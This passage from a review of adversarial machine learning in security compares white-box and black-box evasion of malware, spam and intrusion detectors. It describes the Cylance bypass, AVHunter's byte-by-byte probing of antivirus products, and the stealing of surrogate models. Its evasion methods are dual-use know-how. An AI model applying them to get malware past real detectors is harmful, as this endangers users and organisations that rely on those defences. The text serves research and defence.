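Masked gradients still turn up, sometimes by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on ballots and found that some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero in computer arithmetic. Standard white-box attacks therefore made these models look more robust than they were. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One resisted attacks using its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks. Another resisted both, and the attack using its true gradients was, as it should be, the strongest or close to it.

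Researchers now routinely use AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a response to the inflated claims of earlier years. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) used it to check that the black-box attack in the set was weaker than the white-box ones. AutoAttack is convenient, but it isn't designed for the particular defence under test, so it can't replace an adaptive attack.

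*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) applies a similar check to malware. It takes white-box attacks as the worst case, then adds attacks that use no gradients. This was necessary because reducing bit depth is a form of rounding, and the 2018 study had broken an image defence of that kind. The gradient-free attacks succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, about as often as the gradient attacks or less. One that uses only labels needed an average of 1,923 queries to reach 18.7%. These results are encouraging, but some defences also mislead gradient-free attacks, so agreement between the two kinds of attack doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

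Adaptive testing doesn't have to be white-box. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that successful adaptive attacks have mostly assumed full access to the model, and that adaptive black-box attacks remain underexplored. It shows that adaptive black-box attacks can also get past leading defences that alter the scores a model returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) judges a defence of this type by whichever of two adaptive black-box attacks does more damage. Researchers who find white-box attackers unrealistic in security could likewise assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but has only as much access to the model as they consider plausible.

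### Exact attacks on decision trees

Gradient attacks don't work against many security classifiers, because these classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists malware, phishing and online fraud among the problems people use such ensembles for. A tester who relied on gradients would find no adversarial examples and might conclude that the classifier was perfectly robust.

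A white-box attacker can read a classifier's decision trees. Suppose a classifier has two trees. The first adds 1 to the score if x₁ is at least 0.5 and otherwise subtracts 1. The second adds 0.5 if x₂ is below 0.6 and otherwise subtracts 1.5. A file at (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.5, so it counts as malicious. Lowering x₁ by slightly more than 0.1 or raising x₂ by 0.2 brings the score to −0.5, which counts as benign. Changing x₁ is the smallest change that works. Two trees have only four combinations of outputs, which can be checked by hand, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as trees are added.

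*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns this search into a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist. Each question in a tree becomes a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Constraints keep the answers consistent (a value below 0.3 is also below 0.5), make each tree give exactly one output, and require the total to cross the threshold. The solver then finds the smallest change that meets all the constraints, or establishes that there is none, in which case no adversarial example exists.

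Kantchelian and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's information because they wanted a guaranteed worst-case bound for the model itself. On handwritten digits, tree ensembles were the easiest to evade of the models they compared, including a neural network. A gradient attack would have made the tree ensembles look hard to evade.

The solver finds the best possible attack, which removes the problem of weak attacks. White-box testing is therefore more informative for trees than for most neural networks, provided the solver finishes. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Chen and colleagues report that one example can take up to an hour. At an hour each, 1,000 files would take one computer about six weeks.

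### Attackers who can make different changes

Even an exact attack covers only the changes the tester permits. The inequality depends on both attackers being able to make the same changes. If a black-box attacker can make a change that the white-box test excluded, passing the test guarantees nothing against that attacker.

A white-box test of the earlier classifier, with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and no rounding, might change each feature by at most 0.08. The file at (0.6, 0.4) starts with a score of 0.5, and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.4, so the file is still classified as malicious and the classifier passes. A real attacker may be able to add as many ordinary Windows functions to a file's imports as they like, and needs only to guess that such functions look harmless. If this raises x₂ from 0.4 to 0.7, the score falls to −0.1 and the file evades detection.

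The mismatch can also make a classifier look worse than it is. The earlier white-box attack succeeded by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.15 each. If an attacker can't make the file's bytes look less random without breaking the program, they can only raise x₂. The score then falls to 0.2, and the classifier still detects the file.

Chen and colleagues use four data points to show how a defence can fail against an attack it wasn't trained to resist. A classifier trained to resist equal changes in every direction gets three of the four right under that kind of attack, but only two when one feature is easier to change than the other and easier to increase than to decrease. Such differences are common in security. For example, removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft.

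A study of spam links on Twitter kept the white-box attacker but assigned a cost to each change the attacker could make. It estimated how costly each feature was to raise or lower, trained tree ensembles with those estimates, and used a solver to search for the lowest-cost evasion. Evading the best model was 10.6 times as costly as evading one trained in the ordinary way. The test assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model, but its result is only as reliable as the cost estimates.

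## The case for judging the whole system and the attacker's costs

Both views treat the attacker's knowledge of the model as the main question. A third view is that the model is only one part of a system, and that attackers take the cheapest way through that system, whether or not this involves fooling the model. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group of academics and staff from three companies, including Meta, give the fullest statement of this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They want threat models to cover every component of a system, and to estimate what an attack costs the attacker and what a defence costs the defender.

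### Getting past every layer

Their main example is spam detection at Facebook. Papers on evading spam filters usually imagine a single classifier that inspects a post, allows or blocks it, and lets the author see the result at once. Facebook has four layers of defence, and a spammer has to get past all of them:

1. The automation layer detects scripts and bots, which also stops attackers who send many test posts in a short time.
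2. The access layer checks whether an account got its permission to post legitimately, or is fake or hijacked.
3. The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, for example how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
4. The application layer checks the content itself. It contains the deep-learning classifiers for nudity or hate speech that research papers usually attack.

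A white-box attack on an image classifier helps spammers get past only the fourth layer. A single spam post earns very little on average, so they have to post a lot, usually with automated tools, which makes it hard to avoid triggering the other layers.

A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked them. The layers share information, so the system may allow an account that looks slightly suspicious fewer actions from then on. A separate component chooses the response, which might be a ban, a CAPTCHA or no action for now, and the same post can get different responses on different occasions. But Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much each layer stops, and they warn that a complex system isn't necessarily hard to evade.

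An attacker can also fool a system without fooling its model. Xiao and colleagues (2019) made images whose content changed when the system resized them for the classifier. The classifier correctly labelled the resized image, but it no longer showed what the attacker had submitted. A white-box test of the classifier alone would have missed the problem.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, found similar weaknesses when they attacked their own organisation's machine-learning systems, which had millions of users. Many came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

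The researchers' attacks seldom worked the first time, even though they had full access and knew every software component and the model's architecture and parameters. They therefore suggest that a system should stop answering anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. This could stop even a white-box attacker, but only if the failed attempts pass through the defender's system. An attacker with their own copy of a malware scanner can test as many inputs as they like without the defender seeing the failures.

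Researchers seldom test whole systems. Apruzzese and colleagues chose the 88 papers in their review from 1,549. Seventy-eight of the 88 considered only deep learning, although many security products use decision trees. About 80% built only the model and no other part of the system. Some attacked real products, but none attacked an "invisible" system such as a typical NIDS.

### Counting the attacker's costs

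Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a system's designer should first compare what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, to estimate roughly how likely the attack is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to assess the risk, and decides whether the risk justifies the cost of a defence.

Few papers report the figures needed to judge an attacker's costs. Of the 88 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% don't mention cost and only three give an amount of money. One used projectors to fool object detectors, and some of the projectors cost a few hundred dollars. The other two give the price of querying commercial services, which came to a few dollars per attack. None of the 88 measured human effort, which can matter more than the number of queries. In one phishing competition, the team that used the fewest queries spent far more time than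 a rival.

In a public exchange on Twitter in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security vendor Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces varied malware with no recognisable trace of the tool takes more work than computing an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool.

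Battista Biggio, who led the 2013 work on evasion attacks, replied that his group had never thought of bypassing a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point but were discussing different attackers, since vendors worry about attacks at scale and many papers study subtle ones. Berlin offered no data for his bet, and a few hours might be enough for a ransomware group with a single victim in mind.

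### When knowing the model pays

The time required could determine whether an attacker learns the model before trying to evade it. Suppose, as an invented example, that reverse engineering a malware scanner takes 80 hours. After that, each attempt to produce a file that evades it takes one hour and succeeds 90% of the time. An attempt without reverse engineering also takes one hour but succeeds only 30% of the time.

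An attacker who knows the model needs 1/0.9 = 1.11 hours per success on average, and a blind attacker needs 1/0.3 = 3.33 hours. Knowledge therefore saves 2.22 hours per success, and the 80 hours pay for themselves after

80 / (1/0.3 − 1/0.9) = 36 successes.

| Successes needed | Expected hours with reverse engineering (invented) | Expected hours blind (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 3 |
| 10 | 91 | 33 |
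| 36 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 191 | 333 |

Someone who needs one file for one victim would waste about two weeks' work by studying the scanner. A group that needs a new file every day would make up the time in about five weeks, if the scanner hadn't changed by then. Some groups have ample resources for this. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* describes attackers with full-time skilled staff and access to global networks of hijacked computers.

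The break-even point depends heavily on how much work each failure causes the attacker. If every failed attempt exposed the attacker's server and took five more hours to put right, learning the model would be worth the effort after only 6 successes. An attacker who must avoid failures may therefore want to know the model even for a small campaign.

Adding other layers of defence makes attacks take longer, but it can also make knowledge of the model more valuable. If those layers stop nine out of ten attempts regardless of what the attacker knows about the model, the success rates fall to 9% and 3%, and each success takes about 11 hours with that knowledge or 33 without it. Many attackers would give up rather than spend that long. For those who continue, reverse engineering the model now saves time overall after 4 successes instead of 36.

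Attackers who send out many files have the most reason to learn a model, but they may also be the easiest to catch. A group that sends out hundreds of files gives the vendor hundreds of chances to notice what they have in common, and if Berlin is right, the group may have only hours to benefit from its 80 hours of work.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) discuss the drawbacks of robust models for the defender. Training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

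To compare the two, they write A for the ordinary model's accuracy, z for the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p for the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. The error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when the robust model's loss of accuracy, z, equals pA, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting what the company pays for the extra training.

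Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors in security are rarely equally harmful. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, their equation would justify using a robust model even if its accuracy were only about 86.3%. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital could do far more harm than ten false alarms, so the same equation can support either using or rejecting the robust model, depending on the harm assumed.

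Their advice that most companies shouldn't build robust models therefore depends heavily on attacks being rare. They put the probability of white-box evasion at about zero, but this is their judgement, not a measurement. They reason that such an attacker would have easier options, as Apruzzese and colleagues do about intruders who control a NIDS. A malware author, for example, could use a common packing tool. They also treat the rate of attacks as fixed, but attackers might well target a classifier more often once they learned it was easy to fool.

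Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk without changing how the model learns:

- Require a credit card or a security key before someone can use the classifier.
- Add rules written by people, if those rules are themselves hard to get around.
- Retrain regularly, so that an attack built for the old model may stop working.
- Have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which limits how many attacks can go unnoticed and gives a better estimate of p.

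These measures suit an online service better than a product on the attacker's own computer, and Raff and colleagues treat antivirus software as one exception. Researchers reverse engineered a list that the antivirus product Cylance used to avoid false alarms, and malicious files containing text from the list then passed as benign. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies in this case, because Cylance sold the product to home users, so anyone could study it. They also recommend assessing the need for robust models at banks, government bodies and companies whose models other businesses build into their products.

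### What practitioners say attackers can reach

Companies that use machine learning tend to give adversarial attacks low priority. In a 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The low priority could reflect a sensible judgement about costs, but many companies may never have weighed them. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Boenisch and colleagues in which many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models.

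Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked about access instead of attitudes. In an anonymous survey of 271 practitioners, they asked what outsiders could see or do:

| Outsiders' access | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Can obtain the model itself | 7.7% |
| Cannot obtain the model | 75.5% |
| Can both obtain the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires | 4.1% |
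| Meet the conditions for evasion if they don't need the model | 34.6% |

These answers support Rosenberg and colleagues' claim that attackers rarely know the model, at least for machine learning in general. They also suggest that evasion by other attackers is a realistic concern for about a third of systems.

About 37% of practitioners allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet most of the black-box attacks with a stated number of queries that Grosse and colleagues reviewed needed that many. Those attacks would also work against systems with a higher limit or no limit, so they are realistic for more than 4.8% of systems.

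Only 13.7% of the respondents worked for cyber security companies, so we can't use the survey to estimate how many malware scanners are open to white-box attacks. The answers also cover only the kinds of access that practitioners know about. Someone whose company ships a model inside an app may say that outsiders can't obtain it, without having considered reverse engineering. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the mobile apps they examined that used machine learning didn't protect their models at all.

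Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher than their figures. They also advise against basing a security assessment on settings that are easy to change. For example, a company might remove its query limit for an important customer and forget that its threat model depended on that limit.

### Where cost estimates can mislead

Some costs are easy to price. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), on manipulating crowdsourced fact-checking, adds up the costs of training a model, acquiring accounts and casting votes. It assumes that the price of each account and vote is constant. This is plausible for the 5 to 15 votes and dozens of accounts it considers, but might not be for thousands. Expertise is harder to price, because a change that takes a specialist ten minutes could take a beginner a month. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the time spent writing the attack's code, but admit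 this measure is imperfect.

Costs are easier to measure when AI agents do the work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on hacking challenges and on investigations of security incidents. In the hacking challenges, an agent gets credit at a given budget only if it spent no more than that amount on the model. The same method could measure what it costs to evade a particular classifier, which would be more useful than the guesses most threat models now rely on.

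Any such estimate will go out of date. If reverse engineering in the invented example took 8 hours instead of 80, it would be worthwhile after 4 successes. Attackers who avoid gradients today could also switch to automated search that doesn't need them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their other defences, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

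A more serious problem is that the company doing the calculation may not be the one that bears the loss. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a vendor whose malware detector misses some ransomware. The customer pays the ransom, while the vendor's contract or insurance protects it from most of the loss. If the customer refuses to pay, the vendor may earn money by helping with the recovery. Concern for their reputation gives vendors some reason to prevent such failures, but a vendor that considered only its own costs could reasonably leave a weak model in place.

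A vendor can also excuse a weak model by pointing to the defences around it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that people who don't distinguish the security of machine learning from general IT security may overestimate established measures. Evtimov and colleagues support layered defences but tell designers to plan for attackers who know those defences and adapt to them.

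Apruzzese and colleagues likewise accept that researchers may assume perfect knowledge. They object only when reviewers reject a defence for considering a more limited attacker who is likely to exist. One of their reviewers distinguished defences that hold up when the attacker can only send queries from defences that work only while the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Low attack rates or high attack costs may be a good reason to accept a defence that relies on the attacker having limited access, but not one that relies on secrecy.

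## Whether attackers can learn the model, and how long the knowledge lasts

Some security software is public to begin with. Google has published Magika, a model that helps Gmail decide which scanners should check an attachment, and the open-source antivirus program ClamAV publishes its signatures. With other products, what an attacker can learn depends largely on where the vendor runs the classifier. Kaspersky, an antivirus vendor that has tested attacks on a classifier similar to its own, describes three arrangements:

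| Where the vendor computes features and runs the model | What an attacker can find on their own computer |
|---|---|
| Both on the customer's computer | The feature code and the model |
| Features on the customer's computer, model on the vendor's servers | The feature code |
| Both on the vendor's servers | Neither |

The last arrangement hides the most, but laws restrict what a vendor may collect from customers' computers, and sending every file would take too much traffic. Kaspersky calls the middle arrangement typical of the industry. A vendor that uses it keeps the model's parameters secret, but anyone who reverse-engineers the software can learn which features the model uses.

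Kaspersky tested how much protection hiding a model's parameters gives. It trained a neural network on about 300 million files and attacked it with full knowledge, changing feature values within limits meant to keep a real file working. About 89% of the malicious files that the network had detected then passed as benign. Kaspersky then simulated an attacker who knew only the features. It trained substitute networks with other architectures on other files, attacked those, and tested the altered feature values on the original network. This worked about as well as the white-box attack and sometimes better, although it needed more steps. As with thermometer encoding, this suggests that the white-box attack was not the strongest possible. Even so, hiding the parameters gave this network little protection once the attacker knew the features.

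### Taking the model out of the product

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small security firm, took apart the antivirus product Cylance, which ran a neural network on the customer's computer. Cylance's developers had obfuscated the code and encrypted the model, but the product had to decrypt the model to use it, so the key was in the code. The researchers didn't need the key at first, because they wrote a small program that passed files to Cylance's own scoring routine and got back an exact score for each file.

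By watching the routine run, they learned that the product turned each file into 7,000 features and used three matrices to reduce these to a single score. This was enough for a white-box attacker to compute gradients, but they didn't compute any. They had noticed that Cylance kept a list of exceptions to correct the model's mistakes, including one for a popular video game. They guessed that the developers had also retrained the model to recognise the game, which might have led it to accept any file containing the same text. When they added text from the game to 384 malicious files, Cylance let 340 of them through.

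The researchers said they were not AI experts. They didn't report how many hours they spent, so we can't tell from their account how much work it takes to gain such knowledge, but it shows that a few people with ordinary reverse-engineering skills could get it from a leading product.

Others could then use the result without repeating the work. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the reported success rate as about 85%, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The center judged the effort to be low, because even unsophisticated attackers could add the text to a file without rewriting the malware. It also expected the researchers' approach to reveal features that attackers could manipulate in other products that use machine learning.

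### Imitating a product through its verdicts

An attacker who can't take a model out of a product may still be able to copy its behaviour. In model stealing, also called model extraction, the attacker submits inputs to the target model and trains a surrogate model on its outputs.

An attacker can copy a simple classifier exactly. If the attacker sees scores and knows that the invented malware classifier (3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5) is linear, they can measure each weight as before and get the constant, −0.5, from one query at (0, 0). In *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) credits Tramer and colleagues with showing that this kind of reconstruction works for linear classifiers in general.

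Antivirus products usually return only a verdict, so the attacker has to find the points where the verdict changes. With x₂ at 0, the invented classifier changes its verdict at x₁ = 0.167, and ten queries, each halving the range, locate this point to within 0.001. Ten more queries with x₂ at 1 locate another point at x₁ = 0.833. The line through the two points is the decision boundary. The attacker still doesn't know whether the weights are 3 and −2 or 6 and −4, but doesn't need to know this to evade the classifier, because both pairs give the same verdicts.

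Real products are much harder to copy. To get a verdict on a set of feature values, an attacker needs a file that produces them, and Rigaki notes that valid new malware is much harder to generate than altered images. Scanning many slightly different versions of a file may also alert the vendor. Two earlier studies that used surrogate models to evade malware detectors ignored the number of queries they made.

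In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) trained surrogates that agreed with antivirus products on up to 99% of files, using fewer than 4,000 queries. They limited the number of queries with active learning, choosing the files whose verdicts they expected to improve the surrogate most. Malware designed to evade a surrogate also got past the real product, though less often than malware designed by querying the product directly. But direct querying was very slow, and easy to notice if the product was connected to the internet.

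High agreement between a surrogate and a product doesn't by itself show that the surrogate has copied the product, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. If each is right on 97% of files and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 94.2%. Making the same mistakes as the product is a better sign of successful imitation, since those mistakes are what an attacker wants to find.

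### Finding the bytes that decide

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tried to learn both which files an antivirus product flags and which bytes in a malicious file cause it to be flagged. They tested their system, AVHunter, on 11 products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, McAfee and ClamAV. AVHunter received only the verdicts, "malicious" or "benign", but it could query the products without limit because they ran on the researchers' own computer.

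AVHunter first overwrites part of a malicious file and scans the file again. It uses the new verdict to choose which part to search next, and continues until it reaches a single critical byte. Finding each critical byte took 19.2 queries on average, close to the 20 halvings needed to narrow a one-megabyte file, the largest size in the study, to one byte. If the product still flags the file with that byte overwritten, AVHunter looks for another. On average, each malicious file took 1.91 seconds and 66.53 queries, which implies three or four critical bytes per file.

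Yang and colleagues then trained a neural network for each product to predict its verdict on a new file and the file's critical regions. On test files, the networks agreed with the products 97.43% of the time. The products were right on 91.46% of these files, so a perfect malware classifier would have agreed with them less often than the networks did. F-Prot is the clearest example, because it was right on only 66.22% of files but its network agreed with it on 97.88%. The network must have learned to predict many of the cases where F-Prot misses malware.

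The regions the networks predicted included 85.07% of the known critical bytes. Only 64.29% of those regions contained a critical byte, but this hardly matters to an attacker because together they covered about 0.05% of a file, or roughly 500 bytes in a megabyte.

Two checks suggest that the critical bytes are real. ClamAV's signatures are public, so Yang and colleagues compared them with what AVHunter had found. Where they could locate the signature in the file, the two overlapped in 97.39% of cases. They also disguised the predicted regions in malicious files, and 83.78% of these files then evaded the products, compared with 9.43% and 20.87% for two general evasion methods. That comparison may be unfair to the general methods, which had to work from AVHunter's imitations instead of the products. Yang and colleagues checked only 48 of the disguised files to see whether they still worked,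 and 44 did.

Learning this detail takes far more queries than imitating the verdicts alone. At the average rate, probing all 120,573 malicious files in the dataset for one product would take about 8 million queries, some 2,000 times as many as Rigaki and Garcia used. A NIDS or cloud service is unlikely to answer that many, but an attacker could run them on their own computer in about 64 hours of unattended scanning.

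### Signatures or a learned model

On average across the products, 93.26% of the malicious files had fewer than 20 critical bytes. This suggests that the products caught these files by looking for fixed sequences of bytes. Overwriting one byte in such a sequence breaks the match, and the product stops flagging the file unless another signature also matches.

A learned model such as EMBER's usually behaves differently, because many of its features describe the whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs, and changing one byte in a million barely affects them. AVHunter would often have to overwrite a long series of bytes before the score fell below the threshold. The products therefore probably used something like a signature to catch the files with few critical bytes. A learned model may have caught some of the other files, but Yang and colleagues limited the search to 20 critical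 bytes per file to keep it practical.

Rosenberg and colleagues may be right that attackers rarely know a classifier's architecture, but that wouldn't have protected these products. AVHunter found the bytes that mattered to the decision without learning the architecture, or even whether a learned model had made the decision. A white-box test of the products' learned models could also have missed this weakness, because much of it seems to lie in the signatures. Both points support the view that testing a model in isolation is a poor guide to a product's security.

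The results are weaker evidence about learned classifiers themselves. Yang and colleagues also tested only static scanning, and a product that watches programs as they run might still catch a file that passed the scan.

### How long the knowledge lasts

Cylance sent out an automatic patch on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight Cyber published its findings, and declared the problem fully fixed. On 7 September, seven weeks after publication, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight Cyber couldn't check this.

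Some of the researchers' knowledge probably remained useful after the patch. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering, but the CERT Coordination Center thought attacks using the remaining features were almost certainly still possible. An attacker who understood how the product computed its features could have looked for new text to add without starting again.

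Yang and colleagues tested seven of the products again as the vendors updated them, to see whether their imitations still matched. On average, the imitations agreed with the products on 97.53% of files at first, 96.39% after three months and 95.94% after seven. Agreement fell most for Windows Defender, from 97.29% to 95.00%. When the researchers scanned the disguised malware again, its evasion rate had fallen by 7.26 percentage points on average and by 16.08 points for Windows Defender.

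Both results probably overstate how long the knowledge would last in real use. The agreement test used the same files each time, and a vendor has little reason to delete signatures that catch old malware. The test doesn't show how well a seven-month-old imitation would predict verdicts on new malware. The disguised files had never left the laboratory, so the vendors had probably never seen them. If a criminal group had sent them to thousands of victims, the vendors could have added new signatures, perhaps within the few hours that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos predicted.

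elShehaby and Matrawy found that knowledge of a NIDS aged much faster. They built three detectors, trained them on a public dataset of network traffic, and retrained them daily for three days. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of each detector on the first day and could change its features directly. elShehaby and Matrawy then tried attacks based on this knowledge against the first day's detector and its two successors. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

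The attacks altered both malicious and harmless traffic, so the overall accuracy figures mix missed intrusions with false alarms. An intruder cares mainly about the share of malicious traffic that a detector still catches. For the attack that takes many small gradient steps (PGD), these shares were:

| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
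| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine (a linear model) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

One round of retraining undid most of the damage. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that if a model keeps changing, careful gradient attacks become little better than random noise. This claim goes further than their results, because the fully connected network still missed about 14% of malicious traffic after two rounds of retraining, and they didn't test random noise for comparison.

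The short experiment may also exaggerate the effect of retraining. Each day, elShehaby and Matrawy drew the training data from all the days so far. If the days were about equal in size, roughly half of the training data on the second day was new. On a system that had run for a year, one more day would add only about 0.3% to the data, so the model would probably change much less. The linear model's complete recovery is surprising, given Goodfellow's finding that linear models trained on different samples learn similar weights. A likely reason is that the dataset contains different attacks on different days, so the detector's task changed between rounds.

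The two studies differ in what the attacker knew and how the defender updated the system. The attacks on the NIDS made small changes that pushed traffic just across the decision boundary, and retraining can shift the whole boundary. AVHunter mostly found the equivalent of signatures. A vendor can add thousands of new signatures without changing the old ones, so knowledge of the old ones remains accurate.

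Whether an attacker's knowledge is still useful therefore depends less on its age than on whether an update has changed the part of the system that the attacker relies on. Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors could keep several independent sets of patterns and choose among them at random for each scan, which would make the critical bytes harder to find.

### Whether AI makes models cheaper to recover

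Skylight Cyber's researchers had to read obfuscated code themselves. AI agents can now do much of this kind of work. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a piece of malware called TinyTurla-NG. The agents worked from the finished programs and the vendors' documentation.

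For the malware, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions to functions in the rebuilt version and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for Intezer to add a feature to it, while the rebuilt Finder still had gaps. Intezer didn't publish how much time or money the work took, and both figures are needed to estimate what it would cost an attacker.

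AI models have improved quickly on SRE-Bench, a standard set of reverse-engineering problems based on private programs. According to OpenAI's results, as reported in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on its first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of Intezer's targets was a security classifier, and there seems to be no public report of AI agents recovering one from a commercial product. The task may be easier than rebuilding a whole application, because an attacker needs only the model and the code that computes its features. The Cylance researchers didn't rebuild the product's own routine, but got exact scores by calling it. But security vendors expect people to take their products apart and can make this harder. Intezer recommends encryption and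 obfuscation against AI agents, though it says only that they "raise the bar", and the Cylance researchers got their scores even though Cylance had used both.

Faster reverse engineering would also weaken the protection that vendors get from regular updates. Suppose a vendor replaces its model every 14 days, and an attacker needs 80 hours, or two working weeks, to recover each version. By the time the attacker finishes, the vendor has replaced the model. If AI agents cut the work to 8 hours, the attacker could use the knowledge for about 13 of the 14 days. The vendor could respond by updating daily, but it would have to check each new model for false alarms before sending it to millions of customers.

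Reverse engineering can't recover a model that the vendor never puts on customers' computers, however capable AI agents become. If agents make reverse engineering easier, vendors have a reason to move their models to their own servers. In Kaspersky's middle arrangement, the code that computes the features would still be on the customer's computer, where an agent could read it.

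## How much knowing the model helps the attacker

An attacker who can't recover a vendor's model can still train a surrogate, build an attack against it and hope the attack transfers to the real one. Researchers measure what white-box knowledge adds by keeping the classifier and the permitted changes the same and varying only what the attacker knows.

### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimated how much of an attack's effect carries over from one model to another. Write u for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at some file, v for the gradient of the target's loss, and ε for the straight-line distance that the attacker may move the file's features. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, a white-box attacker moves along v and raises the target's loss by ε‖v‖. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along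 u and raises it by

ε‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the surrogate is as good as the target. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack does nothing.

Suppose the target is the invented malware classifier, with weights 3 and −2, and the surrogate has learned weights 1 and −3. Then

cos θ = (3·1 + 2·3) / (√13 · √10) = 0.79

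To get the file at (0.6, 0.4) past the target, the white-box attacker has to move it by 0.139 and the attacker with the surrogate by 0.176, about 27% further. With Goodfellow's one-step attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient, the surrogate would work as well as the target, because the weights of both models have the same signs.

Models trained separately on similar data often have similar gradients, as Goodfellow's two linear models did, and this helps attacks transfer between them. Demontis and colleagues also found that a target with large gradients is easier to fool with attacks built on any surrogate, and that an attack may exploit a quirk the target doesn't share if the surrogate's loss would change a lot with a different training sample. Attacks transfer better if they go well past the surrogate's decision boundary, because the target's boundary may be a little further away.

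The strongest attack on a surrogate isn't always the one that transfers best. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained to imitate a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that classified Windows programs. The one-step attack fooled the forest up to 52.9% of the time, while PGD, which took ten smaller steps, fooled it up to 45.2% of the time. The researchers think PGD fitted its changes too closely to the surrogate. But its changes were also about 21% smaller on average, which could explain part of the difference. The forest also misclassified nearly 12% of files before any attack.

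### Two labels instead of a thousand

An image classifier may have a thousand labels, and a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, such as "fire engine" for a photo of a cat. If the surrogate classifies the altered photo as a fire engine but the target classifies it as a dog, the attack has failed, even though the target is wrong. A malware classifier has only two labels, so any malicious file it misclassifies passes as benign, which is what the attacker wants.

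Surrogates can help even with the harder task of getting a classifier to output a specific wrong label. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) combined them with queries and needed about 500 queries for a targeted attack on Google's image service. An attacker who can't send queries can't correct an image that gets a label other than the intended one.

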